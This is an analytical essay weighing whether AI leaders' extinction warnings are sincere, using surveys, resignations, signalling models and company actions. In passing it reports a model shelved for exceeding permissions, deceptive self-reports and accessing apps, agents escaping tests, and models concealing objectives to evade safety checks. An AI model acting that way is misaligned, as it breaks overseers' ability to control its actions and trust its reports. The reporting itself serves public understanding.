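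Alexander dates Amodei's discussion of whether superintelligent AI could destroy humanity to this debate, but Amodei mostly argued the less alarmed side. In Open Philanthropy's edited transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that makes people happy by making them smile, then fills the universe with smiling faces once it has the power. Amodei objected that such an AI would have "a very brittle model of the world", and MIRI recorded that he found this kind of failure implausible. He suggested that many potentially world-ending AIs would break down in some other way first. He also thought it would be fairly easy to rally people behind safety.

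Amodei accepted that a very capable AI could in principle have worthless goals, and that keeping general AI within limits would be much harder than building a Mars rover. So he had thought hard about the problem before he could profit from it, but he wasn't yet giving the warnings he gave in 2026.

By July 2017 Dario Amodei was working on safety at OpenAI, then still a non-profit. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview, published as *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017), that he saw no reason in principle why AI couldn't destroy humanity. He wanted people to take this seriously "as a tail risk", meaning an unlikely but terrible outcome, and rejected the view that it was the default. He thought there was maybe a more than 50% chance that it would become clear how to make AI safe, and compared his work to installing a fire alarm. He also said that he wasn't trying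 to slow AI down, though nine years later he was asking for laws that would slow it down.

Amodei may have become more alarmed because he learned more about AI, or because he now had a company to run. Notes of another conversation that month support the first explanation. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (jefftk, 2017) reports that Amodei thought the risk would be much higher if general AI needed only "extensions of what we have today and a lot of scaling", because researchers would then have less time to work on safety. This was more than three years before he co-founded Anthropic, and he now thinks AI is developing in roughly that way.

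Amodei's views have changed least on arms races. In the 2017 interview he worried that more organisations would join in once they saw how powerful AI was, and hoped that they would cooperate. That year, according to a New Yorker article that Alexander quotes, Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Hedley suggested to OpenAI's executives that a coalition of AI labs might eventually coordinate with an international body like NATO. Amodei's pacing plan of September 2026 similarly has companies agree on limits first and governments negotiate afterwards.

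The phrase "exact same warnings" fits Altman better. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a 2015 blog post written before OpenAI existed, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought it was more likely to wipe people out through indifference than malice, much as people kill bacteria when they wash their hands. He also wrote about recursive self-improvement and warned that progress might look slow and then suddenly "go vertical". But he declined to guess whether such AI was ten years away or a hundred.

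Altman announced OpenAI with Musk that December, so a cynic could read the post as preparation for the launch. A commenter on *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* suggested that he played up the risk of extinction to get funding and support, then played it down when that became more profitable. The essay's author guessed that Altman believed in the risk in 2015, because Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had come out the year before and made such views common among people like him. Altman's post recommends the book. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* that when Altman addressed Congress in 2023, he listed dangers such as disinformation but left out extinction. His early post makes it unlikely that he invented the danger for OpenAI's customers, but his record doesn't show how strongly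 he believes in it now.

Musk paid for research into the risks of AI before he co-founded OpenAI. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) reports that he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute to pass on to researchers. At the time, two of the main organisations in the field each had a budget of about $1 million a year.

The case that concern came before a stake is weakest for Hassabis, who founded DeepMind in 2010, before most of this debate. His co-founder Shane Legg called superintelligent AI the "number one risk for this century", and when Google bought DeepMind, the founders made it promise to set up an ethics board. Both happened after the founders had a company, so they show that the concern is old but not that it was disinterested.

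#### Believers start companies

These early statements are strong evidence that the leaders didn't make up the danger for profit, but much weaker evidence that they are right. People can sincerely hold a mistaken belief for 13 years, and in 2015 nobody had AI agents to observe, so Altman's post relied on analogies with evolution and the human brain.

The early statements also don't show that belief and interest are separate. Ó hÉigeartaigh's point that believers are more likely to work at AI companies applies to founding them too. Suppose 50 of 1,000 AI researchers believe AI will soon be enormously powerful, and 10 of those 50 and 5 of the other 950 found AI companies. Two thirds of the founders would then be believers, though believers make up only 5% of the field. The founders' agreement with each other would mostly reflect who chose to become a founder.

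Musk and Altman said they wanted OpenAI to spread the benefits of AI as widely as possible, partly out of concern about its dangers. Alexander attacked the plan in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, with a parable about elites who stop any one country from monopolising atomic bombs by sending every household instructions for building one. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they too told Altman and Musk the idea seemed foolish, and that before Amodei joined OpenAI they advised him against his push to scale up AI. By this account, the founders had heard the argument that building AI would increase the danger, and went ahead anyway.

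### The survey of researchers

Alexander bases his claim about outside experts mainly on a 2024 survey of 1,580 people, mostly academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half put the risk of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" at 10% or more, and 72% wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority.

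The survey is one of a series by AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace. For the previous one, in October 2023, the group wrote to every author it could find from six leading publication venues. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses, a rate of 15%. On the basic extinction question, the median answer was 5%. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures.

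The share of worried researchers seems to have grown between 2023 and 2024, though it is uncertain by how much. AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents one of three versions of the question, and one version already had a median answer of 10% in 2023.

#### Who refuses to answer?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, read the questions in AI Impacts' 2023 survey and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some asked respondents to assume that people will eventually build machines that outperform humans at every task, which not all researchers accept. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face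 noted that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Other critics objected to AI Impacts' funding from effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good it can with its resources and whose members worry a lot about AI.

If worried people reply to a survey and sceptics refuse, the results will look too alarming. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) suggests how strong this effect can be. People who chose to attend a Harvard event on AI risk put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at about 50% beforehand, ten times the researchers' median. However, the researchers had answered a slightly different question more than two years earlier.

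If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, and they made up half the respondents, they would be a third of the field. That would still be a lot of worried researchers, but Alexander couldn't say "over half".

AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, makes a good case that such bias was limited. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Most usefully, the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and who had no obvious reason to answer out of alarm.

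That check makes the result more representative but less informed. Many respondents were estimating the probability of something they had hardly considered, and 5% can simply mean "very unlikely". Dietterich doubted that most of them had carefully analysed the risk, and AI Impacts itself sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. The survey is good evidence that worry about extinction is common among researchers who don't run AI companies, but poor evidence for any particular probability.

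#### Agreement on danger, disagreement on pace

The companies warn about speed as well as danger, but the researchers expected much slower progress. In the 2023 survey, they gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. In 2026, Amodei wrote about "powerful AI" arriving in one or two years. That is a lower bar, and AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, but these differences probably don't explain the whole gap.

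Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a similar split among 111 AI experts. Of these, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% thought people generally overstated those risks, and 42% thought human-level AI was too far away to worry about. Only 27% thought existing methods could produce it.

In Field's survey, experts in industry were slightly more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated, averaging 3.57 on a five-point scale against 3.27. If a financial stake made people alarmed, we would expect the opposite. But fewer than 20 of the experts worked in industry, and only 10% of the people Field contacted replied, so the difference could easily be chance.

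Field also found that the least worried experts knew the least about AI safety. Only 21% of the whole sample had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Learning the arguments may make people worried, or people who are already worried may be more likely to learn them. The most worried experts knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

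### The Coxon resignation

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, in seven posts on X. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He thought the solution might require a temporary ban on improving AI models.

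Coxon also wrote that executives chose sensible-sounding words for the press and expressed their fear in private. This implies that the companies' public warnings were too mild, which is the opposite of the hype charge.

paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, reports that the first post had 169 million views within five days, compared with 6 million for a similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024. The blogger attributes this to the replies. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan that was "clearly on track". Two other Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". The company's official statement was about the strength of its safeguards.

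Amodei told CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob [Coxon] much more than I disagree with him." They agreed more about the danger than about what to do. Coxon had suggested a ban and objected to private companies making such decisions, while Amodei had written in an essay the day before that pacing didn't mean halting training.

Accounts differ on how much Coxon gave up. Alexander writes that it was probably millions of dollars in shares. According to paddo, Coxon had joined Anthropic only in July and left before any of his shares had vested, or become his to keep. Both can be right, because he would have lost pay he could have earned by staying but no money he already had. Daniel Kokotajlo took a clearer risk when he left OpenAI in 2024, because he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, which could have cost him $2 million in shares.

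Some sceptics pointed out that the Wall Street Journal ran an exclusive with Coxon 18 minutes before his posts appeared. The timing shows that he planned the publicity, as people who resign in protest often do. It has no bearing on the replies from Anthropic's current staff, which are the stronger evidence that the fear inside the company is real.

In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026), an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, the writer Ioan Marc Jones complained that Coxon gave little detail about how AI would kill everyone and no evidence that it would. He called Hubinger's 10% a "nice round number" and the whole episode criti-hype. Jones is right that neither Coxon nor Hubinger offered an argument readers could check, and that journalists should have pressed them for one. But he also writes that rogue AI could build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and calls these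 serious risks, which is part of the explanation he says is missing. He and Coxon disagree mostly about how likely and how large the disaster is.

Resignations also give a lopsided picture of what staff believe, because employees who leave over a danger they find unbearable make headlines, while those who leave for a better salary, or stay and think the fears are silly, do not. Coxon's and Kokotajlo's cases show that some insiders are frightened enough to give up money, but they don't show how many are.

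### How independent is the agreement?

Many of the people who warn about AI have known each other for years, so they may not have reached their conclusions independently. Agreement among ten people is strong evidence if each reached the conclusion separately, but it is little stronger than one person's opinion if they all got it from the same book.

Paul Christiano and the AI Impacts survey of researchers, which Alexander counts as outside support for Amodei, come from the same small community as Amodei. MIRI described Amodei in 2014 as a member of the effective altruism community. Holden Karnofsky, who took part in a debate with him, was co-head of GiveWell, the charity evaluator that later reported on Musk's donation. Christiano's work for MIRI came up in that debate. He later worked on safety with Amodei at OpenAI, then left to found a non-profit and put the chance of disaster at about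 50%. AI Impacts received money from Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of GiveWell.

Alexander also belongs to the AI safety community. He writes in *Against SURA* (2026) that until about 2023 the community thought a global pause unlikely and prepared for a race instead. The plan was for companies that took the danger seriously to stay in front and use their lead to make AI safe. Alexander still wants to keep this plan as a backup, so he has a reason to defend the motives of the people carrying it out, though that doesn't make his evidence wrong.

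Vitalik Buterin (2026), who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and has long admired Alexander, replies to him in *Contra Scott on SURA*. Buterin doesn't doubt that many people in the companies are sincere. He says that when outsiders learn these people expect superintelligence to threaten the world and are still building it at full speed, they ask, "IS THIS SOME KIND OF DEATH CULT?" He argues that the Bay Area's AI thinkers have turned from serving a broad coalition to serving a narrow one. If he is right, their agreement could reinforce a mistake, especially the belief that the danger is a reason for their own side to go faster.

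Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are better witnesses. They helped invent deep learning, the method behind current AI, and shared the 2018 Turing Award for it with Yann LeCun. Both began warning about extinction in 2023, late in their careers, and had to accept that their own work might be dangerous. Bengio said he regretted his life's work. Bengio had no ties to a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until he quit in 2023, so Alexander is wrong to write that neither had such ties. LeCun, who now runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he isn't worried.

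*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates of the chance of disaster from AI. The estimates are only roughly comparable, because some people count only extinction as disaster, while others include humanity permanently losing power.

| Person | Position | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Left Google in 2023 | 10–20% |
| Yoshua Bengio | University scientist | 20% |
| Dario Amodei | Heads Anthropic | 10–25% |
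| Elon Musk | Runs an AI company | 10–30% |
| Yann LeCun | Runs an AI company | Below 0.01% |

The three people in the table who run AI companies gave both the highest and the lowest estimates, so a financial stake doesn't explain who is worried. Amodei's estimate is also close to those of Hinton and Bengio, who have much less to gain. David Krueger, who worked on AI before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the idea that the warnings are a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false", according to openparliament.ca. He acknowledged that chief executives might sometimes exaggerate to promote their products.

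The disagreement between LeCun and his two fellow prizewinners is harder to dismiss, because all three know the technology as well as anyone. Their estimates of the danger differ by a factor of more than a thousand, which suggests that knowing how AI works isn't enough to tell how dangerous it will become.

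## Do the companies act as if they believed their warnings?

Amodei and Altman worried about AI before they ran AI companies, but they may have since changed their minds or stopped acting on that worry. Their companies' choices when safety costs money are better evidence of what they believe now.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can still be informative. In their model, a speaker has information that a listener needs in order to decide what to do. If both want the same outcome, the listener can take the speaker's word. The further their interests diverge, the vaguer the speaker's credible statements become, and if they diverge enough, the listener should ignore the speaker altogether.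 AI companies and the public both want to avoid a catastrophe, but the companies also want customers, investors and favorable laws, so their warnings should count as weak evidence.

Actions can be more convincing than warnings, because some cost too much to be worth faking. Michael Spence showed this for education in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Suppose able workers are worth 2 to an employer and the rest are worth 1. A year of college costs able workers 0.5 and the others 1, because the others find it harder. An employer who can't tell the workers apart offers wages of 2 to anyone with a year and a half of college and 1 to everyone else. That much college costs able workers 0.75, which is less than the 1 they gain in wages, so they go. The others don't, because it would cost them 1.5. The employer can therefore identify the able workers by their schooling, even if college taught them nothing.

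The same reasoning applies to safety measures. A company that believes its warnings gains from a measure in two ways, by looking responsible and by reducing a danger it cares about. A company that is pretending sees no danger, so it gains only by looking responsible. A measure therefore separates believers from pretenders only if it costs more than looking responsible is worth, but less than the two gains combined. If looking responsible is worth more than the cost, pretenders will take the measure too. If the measure removes hardly any danger, because rivals carry on regardless, even believers may not take it.

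Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of 100 AI companies believe their warnings and 70 only pretend to. An observer who knows this starts out 30% confident that any one of them is a believer. If 90% of believers and 60% of pretenders issue warnings, 27 believers and 42 pretenders will warn, so hearing a warning raises the observer's confidence to 39% (27 out of 69). Now suppose the observer looks instead at whether the company takes a costly step that 50% of believers and 10% of pretenders take. Fifteen believers and 7 pretenders will take it, so seeing the step raises confidence from 30% to 68% (15 out of 22). If the company doesn't take the step, confidence falls to 19% (15 out of 78).

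The result depends heavily on how tempting the step is to pretenders. If the step also brings in business, and 40% of pretenders take it, seeing it raises confidence only to 35%, a smaller increase than the warning produced. So judging each thing the companies have done requires knowing what they gave up and whether they also benefited.

### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Lotz reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Amodei was willing to extend it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

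The cost is hard to estimate from outside. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17.0 billion. If releasing its next model six weeks late cut Anthropic's sales by a tenth for six weeks, it would lose about $0.8 billion, or 1% of what it had just raised from its share sale. The loss would be larger if customers left for a rival and stayed there. But Anthropic was also short of computing power, and spent $5.0 billion that quarter renting capacity at short notice, which costs much more than booking it years ahead. Any machines the delay freed could save it some of that money.

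Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. For a company worth around $1.5 trillion, that is a gain of more than $100 billion. Amodei couldn't have counted on the rise, but it makes the delay look less like a sacrifice.

The delay also does little to slow AI down. In the AI Futures Project's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The estimate is consistent with Amodei's "very substantial", since a product can reach customers six weeks late while the research behind later products hardly slows. It also leaves out some of the delay's potential benefit. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the world is safer even if the next dangerous capability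 is postponed by only a few days.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic gave up anything. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the pause was "safety-washing". Perhaps Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that if the company was using the announcement as cover, an employee would blow the whistle. That's plausible if the company lied outright, but less plausible if the delay happened to fit its schedule.

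Under Anthropic's other new restriction, the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei presented this as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the period could grow over time. He proposed that legislation set the period at 60 to 90 days.

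In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much the waiting period would delay superintelligence. The table combines their results with the project's own.

| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
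|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

These aren't independent estimates, since they come from one model of how AI development might speed up, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is large. They also assume that the company keeps following the rule throughout the period when AI is accelerating its own development. The estimated effect is small because researchers keep using the previous model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse.

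Gould and Bostock point out that this is far less than the extra year or two Amodei had hoped for in September. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September plan to slowing down to 50. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wrote that his earlier figure of 50 should have been 85, and that the driver needs to stop the car.

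A two-week waiting period is a small enough sacrifice that Anthropic could easily agree to it without believing its own warnings, especially since the company decides which models count as advancing the frontier and which research counts as improving capabilities. The wait may be useful mainly as practice. If it reaches 60 days while rivals have none, it will be much more convincing evidence that Anthropic believes what it says.

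### Access for evaluators

Anthropic's offer to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have is a better signal than the 14-day wait, although it won't delay anything by itself. As in Spence's example, the signal is riskier for a pretender than for a believer, because a company that is cutting corners has more for an evaluator to find. The offer also makes some of Anthropic's other statements harder to fake, since evaluators with that access could notice a sham delay or a broken waiting period.

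Amodei reported that the evaluators had begun work by the end of November. For an honest company, the main drawbacks are the staff time, the risk of leaked trade secrets and some embarrassing findings. In return, customers and regulators may trust the company more. Anthropic also asked governments to impose the same requirement on its competitors, which would remove any disadvantage. But admitting evaluators would be weak evidence of sincerity if Anthropic could hide whatever it liked, stop them from publishing, or dismiss them after an unwelcome report.

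### OpenAI's shelved model

In late September OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its permissions and one of how it reported its own actions. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites a New York Times report that also attributes the decision to safety standards.

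OpenAI gave up a valuable release when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected the model to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. But the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before, so its customers already had several new models. Davis (2026), summarising the Wall Street Journal's story, adds that OpenAI would go on using the same base model for research. OpenAI therefore kept most of the work behind the cancelled release, and by November Epoch AI was already testing GPT-6.2 Astra.

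A company that didn't believe AI could cause human extinction might have made the same decision. Businesses don't want software that exceeds its permissions and then misreports what it did, and after the Hugging Face attack another incident could have been very expensive for OpenAI. The cancellation is good evidence that safety tests can stop a release at OpenAI, which outsiders had reason to doubt, but much weaker evidence that the company's leaders believe their larger warnings.

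### A refusal that cost Anthropic business

Anthropic has faced more visible consequences for a principle that has little to do with losing control of AI. After the company refused to let its technology be used for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, President Trump said in February that he had directed all federal agencies to stop using it, and the defence department designated the company a national security risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but that a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September.

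The dispute may have won Anthropic some admirers, but the company could have ended it at any time by giving in, and it didn't. This supports Amodei's claim that the company has given up revenue for its mission "at many points". Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, and adds that at other times it doesn't. But a company could refuse to help with surveillance without believing that AI could escape human control, so the refusal is evidence about Anthropic's character more than about whether it believes this warning.

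### The race continues

Meanwhile, Anthropic was preparing to build much more AI. By early November it had promised to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing power and the buildings and equipment to support it. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Its commitment to Google's cloud service alone rose by $6.8 billion between two versions of its securities filing a week apart.

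Signing those contracts was also a costly signal, but of a different belief, that AI progress will continue. A company that privately expected progress to stall would be foolish to promise so much money, so Anthropic almost certainly means what it says about the pace. But the contracts give it a strong reason not to slow down, because it will owe much of the money whether or not it has a better model to sell.

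Amodei's pacing plan calls for admitting evaluators, but it also depends on rivals and governments. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That makes the plan more practical, but it also makes proposing it weak evidence that a company believes its warnings, since a company gives up little by offering to slow down if all its rivals do. Agreeing to the plan required giving up even less, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis had all agreed by the evening of the day the essay appeared, according to Parekh's *'All Together Now' in AI* (2026).

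Several critics concluded that the companies didn't mean their warnings. In June Giansiracusa told Scientific American that Amodei "wants to keep going full speed ahead", and the magazine noted that Anthropic gave few specifics. The technology writer Alex Shultz reached a similar verdict on 10 September in *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren't Serious About Slowing Down* (2026), complaining that when AI agents escaped their tests, the companies admitted it late and casually. However, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that some temporary changes Anthropic had made to its pace by early September were "a good first step", but that the industry needed pacing that outsiders could predict and verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

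Giansiracusa and Shultz made their criticisms before Amodei proposed pacing and before OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's later measures partly answer Giansiracusa's criticism, since a company literally going at full speed wouldn't postpone its next training run. Adler's objection still stands, because the delay was another one-off decision. Anthropic could satisfy him by publishing a rule in advance, such as a security standard it must meet before each training run, and letting the evaluators confirm that it had complied.

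The companies' racing is weaker evidence of insincerity than it first appears, because a sincere company that feels trapped in a race behaves much like an insincere one. Suppose 85% of companies that believe their warnings would keep racing, as would 95% of those that don't. An observer who was 68% confident that a company believed its warning should drop only to 66% after seeing it race. Racing would be much stronger evidence of insincerity if most sincere companies would stop, and whether they would depends on whether stopping alone makes sense.

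### Does stopping alone hand the lead to someone worse?

The companies reply that if one careful developer stops, less careful ones will take its place. Many of their staff accept at least part of this. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that each company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for a joint slowdown.

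Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, illustrated the argument with numbers. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is an 80% chance that things will go well if it develops powerful AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if somebody else does. A company with these beliefs can sincerely fear the 20% chance of disaster from its own product and still build it, because stopping would make the world more dangerous.

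The argument has a weakness, which is that it works just as well when the odds are much worse. If the chance of success is 20% if Anthropic carries on and 10% if it stops, the argument still justifies carrying on, although disaster is four times as likely as success. Any company that thinks it is a little more careful than its rivals can also use the argument, and most companies probably think that. Pachocki gave a version of it for OpenAI. If each developer cites the others, all of them can keep racing with a clear conscience towards an outcome none of them wants.

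Dearnaley's comparison also leaves out the possibilities that Anthropic races and loses, and that its racing makes the others hurry. Suppose Anthropic has a 40% chance of getting there first. Dearnaley's figures then give a 68% chance of a good outcome if it races (0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 60%) and 60% if it stops. But if the extra competition leaves everyone less time for safety, and that lowers the chance of a good outcome by 10 percentage points whoever wins, racing gives 58%, slightly worse than stopping. Mowshowitz makes this objection without the numbers, arguing that Anthropic's attempt to lead on safety by building the best models encourages its rivals to race as well.

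Nobody knows the real figures, so the reply can't be dismissed. Some developers, in China for example, might well carry on whatever Anthropic did. But a company could use this reply to excuse almost anything, so it needs to set limits before it is tempted. Amodei offers one when he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody can build AI safely. The promise would be much more credible if he named the test results that would change his mind and let someone else run the tests.

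Even if the reply is correct, it excuses only what a company must do to keep up, not poor security, hiding incidents, or opposing laws that would slow every competitor equally. A company that feels trapped in a race should welcome such laws. By that standard, Anthropic, which came round to California's safety bill in 2024, has done better than OpenAI, which opposed it.

### What Anthropic told investors

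Anthropic also had to describe its business in a registration statement, which it filed on 26 October 2026 and amended on 2 November. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company over an important falsehood or omission in its registration statement, without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

The filing gives specifics as well as a general warning of existential risk. According to Nolan, Anthropic wrote that this concern exists even "within our organization". It told investors that its models write much of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research, and that misaligned behaviour could undermine this work. It said models had got better at evading some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, so it might become less able to measure their alignment. It also warned that the whole insurance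 industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

The list of risks is also very long, though length is a poor measure of alarm. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that it runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that it fills 93 pages, compared with 38 for the rocket and AI company SpaceX. But the list from Quantinuum, a quantum computer maker that is not generally seen as a threat to humanity, is 50,400 words long.

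Adding a warning to such a filing carries little risk, since the legal danger lies mostly in leaving one out. But the warnings do show that Anthropic tells investors roughly what it tells everyone else. If it had called AI an existential danger on its blog and left this out of the filing, it would have been hard not to conclude that the blog was for show.

In other respects, Anthropic sounded calmer in the filing than in its essays. Mowshowitz (2026) read the filing closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and concluded that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objected that the filing included little about the risks to everyone else, though that is mostly because the law requires companies to disclose risks to investors.

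The statements about plans are more revealing, because investors will rely on them and can check them later. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. He also found that, apart from letting evaluators in, Anthropic offered to pace itself only if the whole industry did. A month later Amodei announced the 14-day wait and the training delay, so Anthropic did slightly more on its own than Mowshowitz expected from the filing.

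In the November amendment, which Rijo quotes, Anthropic also described current progress more cautiously than Amodei had in September. He had written that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer. Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The policy has its own threshold, so the statements don't contradict each other, but few readers of the September essay would have guessed that Anthropic hadn't yet reached it.

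Anthropic can't easily blame its shareholders if it fails to slow down. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh investors' profits against the interests of other people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), a company owned by Amodei and the six other founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the board. New shareholders who dislike a delay can sell their shares, but they can't outvote the founders to prevent it.

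## How accurate were earlier warnings and forecasts?

Some forecasts by AI companies' leaders can now be checked because their dates have passed. The leaders often expected AI capabilities too early, but they were usually off by less than the sceptics, who expected them too late. Warnings about harm are harder to check because few of them gave a date.

A forecast needs a deadline and a measurable outcome before anyone can score it. "AI will transform work" has neither, so it can never be proved wrong. A fair test also needs a rival forecast for comparison, since forecasters deserve no credit for a prediction that everyone else made too.

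A forecasting tournament in 2022 met all three conditions. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record, gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. AI reached that score in July 2025, as the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. The Brier score, a common way to grade such forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The superforecasters score (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. A forecast of 50% would score 0.25. A fair verdict needs many questions, not one miss, because about one in 43 events with a 2.3% chance should happen.

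Forecasts of capability and forecasts of harm also need separate scores, because a forecaster can be right about capability and wrong about harm. AI causes harm only if it is capable enough, somebody misuses it or loses control of it, and the defences fail.

### The GPT-2 warning

*Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced OpenAI's text generator GPT-2, but OpenAI released only a much smaller version of it. OpenAI wrote that it was holding the full model back "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology", such as fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing. The announcement doesn't contain the phrase "too dangerous", though people often recall OpenAI saying that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. Amodei and Clark, who both later co-founded Anthropic, co-wrote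 the announcement.

The digital-rights group EFF criticised OpenAI that month for hinting at dangers without backing them up. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and published the full model in November 2019. People rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 they gave a version half the size. By that November, OpenAI's partners had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat.

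The original warning gave no date or probability, so it can't be scored properly. OpenAI seems to have worried too much about GPT-2 itself. Its broader prediction in August 2019, that the problems of large models would "grow, rather than diminish, over time", did better. The company later dealt with real misuse of its more capable models, though it found that this often came "in different forms than we feared most".

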